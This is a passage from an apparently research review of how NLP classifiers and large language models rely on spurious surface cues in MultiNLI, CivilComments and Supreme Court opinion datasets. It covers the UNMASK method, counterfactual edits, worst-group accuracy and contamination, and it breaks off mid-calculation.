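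### How UNMASK finds and tests a pattern

GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a rule, a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For example, one rule returns true if a MultiNLI hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, including "never", "not" and "didn't". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the rules, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. On MultiNLI, 172 of 625 candidate rules remained after these checks and the removal of near-duplicates.

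A statistical filter then keeps the rules that correlate with a label. It uses the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The ratio must be at least 1.5 and statistically significant, first in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%. UNMASK ranks the remaining patterns by their odds ratio, by the share of the label's examples that they match and by how often a match has that label, and keeps the top ten. (The introduction to *UNMASK* gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" alone, but the detailed results give exactly this figure for the 21-word rule, so it probably belongs to the whole list.)

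Before editing any text, UNMASK takes examples that have the pattern but not its associated label, and checks whether the model wrongly predicts that label more often than it does on examples without the pattern. This was true of all ten patterns on both datasets. The check still compares groups of different texts, so it has the same weakness as worst-group accuracy.

For the direct test, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without knowing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The mean shift over $n$ accepted edits is

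$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[\, p_\theta(y_k \mid x_j') - p_\theta(y_k \mid x_j) \,\big]$$

where $x_j$ is the original text, $x_j'$ the edited one, and $p_\theta(y_k \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to the associated label $y_k$. Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.92 before an edit and 0.80 after it. The shift is −12 points, although the model's answer stays the same. UNMASK counts a pattern as exploited if the mean shift is below −3 points and statistically significant at the 1% level.

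In one published edit, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis denies this for both, on the grounds that "no one knows this construction style". The label is contradiction, and the word "no" triggers the negation rule. GPT-4o changed the hypothesis to state that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style "is unknown". The pair is still a contradiction, but the rule now returns false.

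But the new hypothesis is still negative. Although GPT-4o was instructed not to replace listed words with synonyms, it used "cannot", which the rule misses because it is not among the 21 words. If the model's prediction doesn't change, the model may be treating "cannot" just as it treated "no".

The edit also removed "all" twice from the premise, because UNMASK targets every pattern it detects in an example at once. If the prediction does move, we can't tell which change caused it. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes the general problem that an estimate of one feature's effect will be biased without a good model of the rest of the text.

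### Ten patterns in MultiNLI

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, with the same verdicts in three training runs of each model.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean shift (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the shorter sentence in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
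| More than 40% of the pair's distinct words in common | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
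| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The shifts appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT exploited.

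Word overlap moved predictions most, by 11 to 15 points, but removing it takes a lot of rewriting. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", which share four words. An edit that leaves at most two shared words might change the hypothesis to "A performer gave the physician money". The answer is still entailment, but getting it right now also requires matching "actor" with "performer" and "doctor" with "physician". A fall in the model's confidence could reflect this extra difficulty rather than reliance on word overlap.

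Neither model met the criteria for exploiting the pattern with the highest odds ratio. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That seems right in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. BERT's shift of −7.4 points was larger than its shifts for two patterns that counted as exploited, and it failed only the significance test. That test used just 27 edited pairs, which by Ravuru and Srivastava's estimate gave it a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough.

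Some edits also change the correct answer. A human reviewer audited 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 kept the label. These were 45 of 50 on MultiNLI and 49 of 50 on CivilComments. The five MultiNLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits did turn contradictions into neutral pairs, even a perfect model's probability of contradiction would fall by about 10 points on average, which is about as large as the largest contradiction shift in the table.

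The difference between the two models is the most convincing result, because both received the same edits. When GPT-4o removed the combination of "there", "was", "is" or "are" with "no" or "none", BERT's probability of contradiction fell by 6.8 points, but RoBERTa's showed no detectable shift on the same 78 pairs. Faulty edits can't easily explain this difference, because an edit that makes the label wrong should lower both models' probabilities.

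RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, the word-overlap test, compared with 52.4% for BERT, although both models relied on all three overlap patterns. On HANS pairs where overlap suggests the wrong answer, Joshi and colleagues found that BERT-base got 12.9% right and RoBERTa-large got 56.2%. On MultiNLI pairs of the same kind, they got 82.5% and 93.6%. HANS uses grammatical constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score on it doesn't measure reliance on overlap alone.

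### Less reliance, but a lower worst-group score

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to form groups for retraining BERT. Retraining only the last layer reduced the average shift on edited pairs by 62%, so BERT seemed to rely much less on the patterns. Yet its worst-group accuracy on the usual six negation groups fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. The worst group, neutral hypotheses with a negation word, had only 87 test pairs, but a 24-point fall is too large to be due to chance. Some of the reduction in shift may not reflect less reliance on the patterns, because a model that becomes less confident in general also shows smaller shifts.

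A product of experts worked better. This method trains BERT together with a small model that sees only the patterns, so BERT gains less from learning them itself. The best version raised worst-group accuracy to 73.2% and HANS accuracy to 65.0%.

### Identities and insults in CivilComments

On CivilComments, the filter selected ten patterns linked to the toxic label. Six contain words for identities, such as religions or sexual orientations, and cover six of the eight identities in *WILDS*, although GPT-4o had no access to the identity annotations. The other four are mentions of social issues such as racism and sexism, frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot".

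The patterns miss male and female identities, probably because their link to toxicity is too weak. In the *WILDS* test set, the odds ratio is about 1.49 for male and 1.29 for female, both below the filter's minimum of 1.5. Christian has an odds ratio of only 0.79, but the patterns still cover it because they combine it with other identities, such as Muslim, which has an odds ratio of 2.5.

Removing the patterns lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 percentage points, far more than any shift on MultiNLI. But these edits removed several patterns at once. A comment with both a racial term and "idiot" would lose both, and the whole drop would count towards each. In a stricter test that removed only one pattern, BERT still relied on nine of the ten, all except interjections.

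Insults had the largest effect, but it is odd to call them a spurious cue, because an insult is a good reason to label a comment toxic. A comment that is still toxic without its insults is also probably harder to recognise as toxic.

Ravuru and Srivastava used the nine patterns to build groups for last-layer retraining. For comparison, they cite Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which used the hand-labelled identities. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried single words chosen by pointwise mutual information, the measure that Gururangan and colleagues had used on MultiNLI. The figures in the table are for BERT and the sixteen groups.

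| Source of the retraining groups | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled identities (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Single words | 59.0 | 64.8 | 90.4 |
| Single words that passed the filter | 59.0 | 68.2 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o's patterns without the filter | 59.0 | 65.1 | 89.7 |
| UNMASK's nine patterns | 59.0 | 71.8 | 91.0 |

UNMASK's automatic groups seem to have worked about as well as hand-labelled ones, with a smaller loss of average accuracy. They reached the highest score, but that doesn't show they are better, because the two teams started from different models and the gain was smaller with UNMASK (12.9 points) than with hand-labelled identities (14.5 points).

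Much of the gain doesn't depend on identities. The single words were all insults and covered none of the eight identities, yet using them raised worst-group accuracy by almost 6 points. Balancing groups by pattern and label also balances toxic and harmless comments, and that alone had helped a lot in *WILDS*.

The ranking also depends on the retraining method. With a product of experts, the single words beat UNMASK's patterns by 3.4 points. Compared with the average of the three simpler approaches, UNMASK's version was more accurate on all eight groups of harmless comments and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones. This looks like another difference in how readily the models answer "toxic".

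With standard training, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7% on CivilComments, 3.3 points below BERT's, and 71.3% on MultiNLI, 9.2 points above BERT's. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining helps models avoid relying on word overlap but tends to go with heavier reliance on demographic shortcuts.

Their own edits don't support the second half of this explanation. For six of the seven identity-related patterns, including the one about racism and sexism, RoBERTa shifted slightly less than BERT. Last-layer retraining also brought RoBERTa to 72.1%, level with BERT. BERT's worst group consisted of toxic comments that mention Christians, so perhaps RoBERTa was just less likely to answer "toxic".

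### Film reviews and preference data

A useful test should also give a negative result when a model doesn't exploit a pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava checked this with BERT on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 (mostly single sentences) and IMDB (full reviews). The filter chose ten patterns for each, such as the presence of "worst" or "terrible" for negative reviews. They had enough examples to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and none counted as exploited. The average shifts were only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

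Editing training examples might lower a model's confidence simply because it has seen the originals but not the edits. This evidently didn't happen on film reviews.

But the result doesn't show that BERT ignores the word "terrible". A review that stays negative without it usually contains other negative words, especially in IMDB, where reviews average about 230 words. Ravuru and Srivastava expected to find no exploited patterns because sentiment words are "what the task measures". By the same reasoning, insults shouldn't count as a spurious cue for toxicity.

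Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on RewardBench2, which uses preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts to test reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. In the safety subset, the odds of being the preferred answer were 25.5 times as high for answers with apologetic language. In the maths subset, they were 22.7 times as high for answers with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step". In a subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the filter. This test used only the discovery and filter stages, so the results are correlations in the data and not evidence about any reward model. An apology may also just be part of a proper refusal.

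### Older tests with edited text

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit SNLI pairs so that the correct label changed, with no unnecessary edits. A good model should change its answer on these edited pairs, whereas in UNMASK it should keep the same answer. BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with an edited hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise.

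The last figure is the most informative about cues in the hypothesis, because when only the premise changes, the hypothesis still contains whatever cues pointed to the old label. A model that read only the hypothesis scored 15.4% on these pairs, far below the 34.6% from always giving the most common label. BERT scored much higher, so it was using the premise too. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 88.3%, which fits UNMASK's finding that sentiment models exploit few simple patterns.

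*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) tested toxicity classifiers by swapping one identity term for another. The baseline network gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. A swap changes much less text than a rewrite by GPT-4o, so the cause of the difference is clearer. But a swap can also change the correct answer, as when "That's so gay", which is often an insult, becomes "That's so straight", which is not.

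Swaps also test only whether a model treats identities differently from each other. When Garg and colleagues replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, the two sentences, which had scored differently, both scored 0.61. The model still seemed to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. UNMASK's edits can detect this because they remove the mention.

A further risk of training on edited texts is that if editors change only some of the valid evidence for a label, the model can learn to treat the rest as irrelevant. Joshi and He (2021) show this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite to explain why they kept their own edits out of training.

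### Why nobody can edit out a decision's direction

UNMASK can find only patterns that a rule about the surface of a text can describe, so it cannot find cues such as topic, style or, in SCOTUS, decision direction. No fixed set of words determines direction, although opinions do contain information about it. Hausladen, Schubert and Ash (2020), in *Text classification of ideological direction in judicial opinions*, predicted direction for US Circuit Court cases with an F1 of 0.65, and *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) uses Supreme Court opinions for the same task.

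Suppose an opinion upholds a robbery conviction because the police search was lawful. The decision is conservative, and the issue area is Criminal Procedure. To make the decision liberal without changing the issue area, an editor would have to let the accused win. Replacing "affirmed" with "reversed" would not be enough, because the rest of the opinion would still contain the argument that the search was lawful. The editor would also have to rewrite that argument, the discussion of earlier cases and the replies to any dissent. If a classifier's prediction then changed, any of the thousands of rewritten words could be the reason.

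If the editor instead keeps the winner and changes the issue, for example by turning the case into a tax dispute that the federal government wins, the label also changes from Criminal Procedure to Federal Taxation, so a good classifier should change its answer. The editor also can't remove the decision's direction and leave everything else in place, because every decision in SCOTUS counts as either liberal or conservative.

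Other legal texts allow smaller edits. *PROSE* (2026) uses a language model to change one element of an offence in a description of a crime, so that a guilty defendant becomes innocent. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) varies details such as religion, sexual orientation or whether a jury took part.

Respondent type in SCOTUS would be easier to test than direction. A researcher could replace the respondent's name with "the respondent" throughout an opinion and see whether the predicted issue area changes. The researcher would also have to remove expressions such as "the State" or "the company", which in some cases are part of what the dispute is about.

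## Large language models on the same three tasks

Almost all the scores so far come from networks of about 100 million parameters, fine-tuned on one of the three datasets. A large language model can attempt the same tasks given only a written instruction (zero-shot prompting) or an instruction with a few labelled examples (few-shot prompting). Researchers seldom report these models' accuracy on the six MultiNLI groups or the 22 SCOTUS groups. Most of the evidence comes from tests on edited sentences, tests of related cues, or overall accuracy.

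### Negation and word overlap

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, took 3,000 pairs from MultiNLI's development set and added a negated clause, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis. The clause is true whatever the premise, so they kept the original label. They also used pairs from HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results in the table don't describe current models.

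| Model | Prompt | MultiNLI, unedited | MultiNLI, negation added | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 85.6 | 54.3 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4 | Three examples | 83.9 | 49.7 | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4 | Three examples, step-by-step reasoning | 83.0 | 67.3 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Zero-shot | 56.7 | 39.8 | 69.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Three examples | 61.7 | 50.0 | 93.3 | 38.7 |
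| Llama 2 70B | Zero-shot | 57.7 | 52.4 | 66.9 | 40.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | Three examples | 57.8 | 45.2 | 100.0 | 3.6 |

GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy falls by 31 points when the negation is added. I doubt that reliance on negation words explains the whole fall. If the premise is about Old Testament quotations, a model might call the longer hypothesis neutral because nothing in the premise supports the added clause about colours. A model that did this every time would get all the entailment pairs wrong. These are about a third of a balanced set, enough to explain a fall of this size even if the model never wrongly answered "contradiction". Two of the six added clauses ("nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change") aren't even logical truths. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when Yuan and colleagues instead added irrelevant phrases without a negation, like "red is red", five times.

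A better test would add the negation to the sentence's own verb and have people label the result. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark of this kind, with 1,500 new pairs built from 500 MultiNLI pairs. Its creators also found that removing a negation from an example in existing inference datasets often leaves the label unchanged. This is some evidence against Joshi and colleagues' view that negation is usually relevant to the answer.

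GPT-4 made almost no errors on the HANS pairs in the table. It did worse on pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. For example, "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" doesn't entail "The senators contacted the artists". GPT-4 got 73.5% of such pairs right zero-shot.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless they reason step by step. The paper's accuracy figures support this only weakly, because a model that starts near chance has little room to fall. ChatGLM3-6B's accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 32.8% when the negation was added, but chance is 33%.

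Newer results suggest the opposite. *JustLogic* (2025) tests deductive reasoning by having models label a statement true, false or uncertain based on a generated paragraph. A rule that checks for word overlap and negation gets 71.8% of the 1,050 test items right without reasoning. To see how much this shortcut helps models, the researchers rescored them on items where the rule doesn't help. GPT-5.5's score fell very little, and its lead over Llama 3 70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points. One of the two rescored subsets leaves out the "uncertain" items, so part of the change there may reflect how readily each model answers "uncertain".

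*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that negation was mostly not a problem for the strongest models (over 90% accuracy overall). The GPT-4o models were an exception and scored at or below chance on three kinds of negated inference in zero-shot tests. Weaker models varied a lot but showed no general failure on negation.

### Cues in the examples of a prompt

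A model can also pick up a cue from the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains six labelled pairs, two of them contradictions, and the sign "#" appears only in those two. A model that then answers "contradiction" for any new pair with "#" has learned a spurious correlation from six examples. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) found that models learn planted cues this way, without any change to their parameters. That experiment used GPT-2 and OPT, which are far weaker than current models.

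Even ordinary examples can change the answers a lot. Yuan and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B three examples chosen at random from MultiNLI. Its accuracy on HANS pairs that are not entailed fell from 40.7% to 3.6%, while its accuracy on entailed pairs rose from 66.9% to 100%. The average of the two fell only from 53.8% to 51.8%. The model had begun to answer "entailment" almost every time. If we looked only at the worst group, we would see a 37-point drop and might blame word overlap instead.

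### False alarms and missed toxicity

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) is a benchmark suite for prompted models that includes CivilComments. HELM uses the dataset's identity annotations to compare accuracy across demographic groups. It describes the people mentioned in a comment as the recipients of its toxicity, but the toxicity isn't always aimed at them.

Accuracy by identity is also hard to interpret when the share of toxic comments differs between identities. On the *WILDS* test set, a model that always answers "not toxic" would be right on 90.6% of comments that mention Christians and 68.5% of those that mention Black people, a gap due entirely to the different shares of comments labeled toxic.

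The largest recent test concerns a different cue, the word "you". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from the Civil Comments archive. The zero-shot prompt used the same four-level question that the crowd raters had answered. Haiku labelled 22% of the comments toxic, compared with 7.6% under the raters' majority vote. The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the raters had judged harmless.

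| Labeller | No "you" | Four or more second-person words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| A single crowd rater | 6% | 10% |

Yue and Vance also compared seven language models on a smaller sample, with each model flagging only as many comments as the raters had. Every model was still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with at least four second-person words as one with none, so Haiku's tendency to answer "toxic" doesn't explain this pattern.

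Their edits are stronger evidence because they change very little text. Haiku classified "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". Ravuru and Srivastava had found that BERT also relies on frequent use of "you", so this cue isn't limited to small models or to fine-tuning on CivilComments.

The errors can mislead anyone who uses the model to study online discussion. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often. In Haiku's labels, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, but in the human labels it falls by 0.12 points. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise.

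Some apparent misses may be errors in the labels. Yue and Vance report that 66% of the comments have only four raters, although another description of the dataset gives a minimum of ten. A comment that 40% of people would call toxic has a 52% chance of being labelled toxic with four raters and a 37% chance with ten.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) looked for false alarms by GPT-4o in a sample of 30,000 harmless Civil Comments. GPT-4o flagged comments with offensive terms at a higher rate, but about half of its false alarms were on comments without any, so offensive terms can't fully explain them.

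*Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, on CivilComments and other datasets. The services tended to flag too much harmless speech about Black and LGBTQIA+ people and to miss hate speech about disabled people. Some also missed more of the hate speech about Asian and Latino people. The eight identities in *WILDS* don't include disabled, Asian or Latino people. Google's service did especially badly on comments about Jewish people in CivilComments.

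These comparisons use different texts for each identity, so the texts may differ in difficulty. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) avoids this by putting different identities into the same sentence. Without this control, the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, a kind of test item that exists only for some groups. The other five errors are about 4% of the statements, close to the rate for other groups.

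With the wording held constant, most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared, but the differences in missed hate speech remained. The test doesn't use CivilComments, but it shows how a large gap between groups can come from the choice of test items. It also suggests that missed hate speech deserves more attention than it usually gets in complaints about biased moderation.

### Issue areas and decision direction

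Results for Supreme Court cases are mostly plain accuracy. Chalkidis (2023), in *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo zero-shot on 1,000 opinions from the *LexGLUE* version of SCOTUS, shortened where necessary to fit the model's 4,000-token limit. Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2024), in *Lawma*, built a much larger benchmark, CaselawQA, from the Supreme Court Database and a similar database for the federal courts of appeals. Its 260 tasks include issue area and decision direction. Each prompt contains a task description, the opinion and a list of possible answers, and prompts in the later tests also include an instruction to think step by step.

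They also fine-tuned open models on all the tasks at once and called the results Lawma. The results from before 2025 are history.

| Model | Year | Set-up | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | Zero-shot | Issue area | 43.8% |
| Best fine-tuned BERT-type model | 2022 | Fine-tuned | Issue area | 76.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | Zero-shot | All Supreme Court tasks | 59.2% |
| Lawma 8B | 2024 | Fine-tuned | All Supreme Court tasks | 86% |
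| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Zero-shot, step by step | All 260 tasks | 78% |
| Lawma 70B | 2025 | Fine-tuned | All 260 tasks | 88% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored under 75% on issue area alone. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested it on only 100 examples for each of the ten tasks they examined closely, so the figure is rough, with a standard error of about 4 points. Still, BERT-Base scored higher in Gee and colleagues' experiment, at 82.6%.

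The likely reason is that a zero-shot model hasn't learned the database's conventions for issue areas. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model needed only a few hundred to a thousand labelled examples to match or beat Claude on seven of the ten tasks. A low zero-shot score on SCOTUS may therefore reflect unfamiliar conventions rather than reliance on a spurious cue. Newer models would probably score higher but would have the same difficulty unless the prompt explained the conventions.

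Showing GPT-4 three examples lowered its accuracy on the Supreme Court tasks from 59.2% to 50.5%. An earlier draft of *Lawma* suggests that the model often repeated one of the three example answers. Chalkidis gives a similar explanation for lower few-shot scores on two other legal datasets with about 100 labels each.

The more recent *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports zero-shot accuracies from 73.3% to 96.7% for seven open models on a simplified version of SCOTUS with two possible answers and 30 cases. These results are limited evidence about the full task, both because the task was simplified and because the standard error with 30 cases is about 7 points at 83% accuracy.

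None of these figures gives a model's accuracy on issue area separately for liberal and conservative decisions. But *Lawma* supports the earlier argument that direction is a poor shortcut, because direction seems to be harder to work out than the issue. On appeals court cases, Lawma 8B identified the general issue 93.2% of the time and the direction of the decision 80.5% of the time. Human coders agreed on the issue in 97.6% of cases and on the direction in 94%. When asked for the direction of the lower court's decision, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than always giving the same answer.

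### Test examples in the training data

Large language models are trained on huge collections of public text, which may include the test sets, a problem called contamination. MultiNLI's development labels and the CivilComments ratings are public. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that general-purpose models have probably been trained on many court opinions, because these are freely available online. The training data may include the opinions without their labels, but the Supreme Court Database is also online, as is much commentary on famous cases.

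Contamination can hide a group gap. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of the test examples in every group, and its accuracy on new examples from group $g$ is $A_g$. Its measured accuracy is then

$$\text{measured } A_g = m + (1-m)A_g$$

so every gap between groups shrinks by the factor $1-m$. With $m = 0.4$, true accuracies of 90% and 70% become 94% and 82%, and a gap of 20 points becomes 12.

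Memorisation can also make an edit look more damaging than it is. If GPT-4 had memorised some MultiNLI development pairs, adding a clause might have made them harder to recognise, and part of its 31-point fall would not be due to negation. Contamination is a less plausible explanation for Haiku's results on CivilComments, because a model reproducing the raters' labels would not flag almost three times as many comments as the raters did.

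One solution is to use new, private test cases. Vals AI, which evaluates language models, did this for a legal benchmark, using court decisions made after the models' training ended. No model scored above 80%, while the best score on the benchmark's previous version was almost 90%. The new questions were also meant to be harder, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from removing contamination. For SCOTUS, this approach would leave very few cases per group, because the court decides fewer than 100 argued cases a year.

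### No training correlation to measure

In BERT's MultiNLI training set, 76% of the examples with a negation word are contradictions, so we can test whether BERT learned that proportion. A prompted model has no training set for the task. If Haiku treats "you" as a sign of toxicity, it may have learned this from insults on the web, from later training on what to consider harmful, or from something else, and people outside Anthropic can't count the examples in its training data.

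By the usual definition, a spurious correlation must hold in the training data, so we can't establish that one exists for large language models on these tasks. Editing a cue in the input can still show whether a model relies on it, since that depends only on the model's predictions. But it doesn't explain where the reliance came from, and we can't apply remedies that reweight training examples.

Researchers can get around this by adding a correlation themselves. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned three Llama models on data with a cue planted at a level of 10% or 90%. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, average accuracy on one instruction-following task was 40.1% at the 10% level and 37.1% at the 90% level. Such experiments measure how easily a model picks up a new cue, but not which cues it already uses.

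Lawma's fine-tuning data are public, so someone could count how often each issue area occurs with liberal and conservative decisions in those data, then measure the model's accuracy in the same 22 groups that Gee and colleagues used. CaselawQA reserves 20% of its cases for testing, about twice the share in SCOTUS, so the smallest group would probably have six or seven test opinions instead of three.

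## Do the benchmarks measure reliance on spurious cues?

Researchers often treat MultiNLI and CivilComments as benchmarks for spurious correlations. Two audits have questioned this, at least for MultiNLI. Neither covers SCOTUS, but some of their tests can be applied to published SCOTUS results.

### Four kinds of subgroup problem

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets, using 20 methods. They distinguish four reasons why a model might fail on a subgroup:

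- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with a particular label in the training data but not in the test data.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalisation: some attribute values appear in testing but never in training.

They derive these from Bayes' theorem by splitting a text into the sound evidence for its label, $x_{\text{core}}$, and the attribute $a$:

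$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Class imbalance distorts $P(y)$, and the other problems distort the middle fraction. The split assumes that the attribute is never part of the valid evidence, which is doubtful for negation.

Yang and colleagues measure imbalance with normalised entropy, which is 1 when all values are equally common. They measure spurious correlation with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when attribute and label are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Cramér's V is another measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The table compares the two text datasets with two popular image benchmarks, Waterbirds (land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds) and CelebA (hair colour in celebrity photos, with gender as the attribute).

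| Dataset | Normalised mutual information | Cramér's V | Attribute entropy | Label entropy | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Spurious correlation, both imbalances |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.61 | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Attribute imbalance |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.67 | Attribute and class imbalance |

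So neither text dataset counts as a case of spurious correlation. For MultiNLI, this result depends heavily on the measure of association. Only 7% of hypotheses contain one of the four negation words, so even if all those hypotheses were contradictions, the normalised mutual information would be only about 0.12, barely above CelebA's. By Cramér's V, MultiNLI is already fairly close to CelebA. The classification of CivilComments is more convincing, since its labels are clearly unbalanced and both measures of association are low.

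The types predict which remedies work. When Yang and colleagues withheld all group labels, no method beat standard training on MultiNLI by more than 0.4 points in the worst group, while the best gain on CivilComments was 5.4 points. Without group labels, many of these methods can only balance the classes, which are already balanced in MultiNLI.

The study also tested balancing the data for only the output layer or only the rest of the network. Balancing the output layer's data added 11.9 points on datasets with class imbalance and 8.1 on those with spurious correlation. On datasets with attribute imbalance, it added nothing, and balancing the data for the rest of the network added only 1.1 points. This is consistent with the study's weak result for last-layer retraining on MultiNLI.

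### Choosing a model by its worst label

Researchers train many versions of a model with different settings and have to choose one. Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation set. Yang and colleagues found that worst-label accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one label, works almost as well and needs no group labels. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule loses compared with choosing the best version on the test set.

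| Rule for choosing | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-label accuracy | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Highest average accuracy | 3.7 | 13.7 | 10.2 |

Poor settings can lower worst-group accuracy by over 70% on image datasets, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023).

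Worst-label accuracy is useful for anyone who can't afford to annotate identities. Its success also fits the earlier evidence that the worst-group score on CivilComments depends largely on how well a model handles toxic comments in general. Using it makes much less difference on MultiNLI, where no label is rare.

Yang and colleagues also warn against using worst-group accuracy alone, because it measures recall within a group, not precision. Across their models, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower precision on the worst label. Suppose one model catches 60% of toxic comments in every group and flags 3% of harmless ones, while another catches 80% and flags 15%. Worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but on the CivilComments test set, with 15,224 toxic and 118,558 harmless comments, the share of flagged comments that are toxic falls from 72% to 41%.

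### How much the attribute tells us about the label

We can compare the three datasets directly by calculating the mutual information from Gee and colleagues' training counts. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label, in bits, when we learn the attribute:

$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - \sum_{a} P(a)\,H(Y \mid a), \qquad H = -\sum_{y} p_y \log_2 p_y$$

MultiNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so $H(Y) = \log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. Among the 14,671 pairs with a negation word, 76.1% are contradictions, 10.4% entailments and 13.6% neutral, which gives an entropy of 1.030 bits. Among the 191,504 pairs without one, the shares are 30.0%, 35.2% and 34.8%, and the entropy is 1.581 bits. Weighting these by how common they are gives

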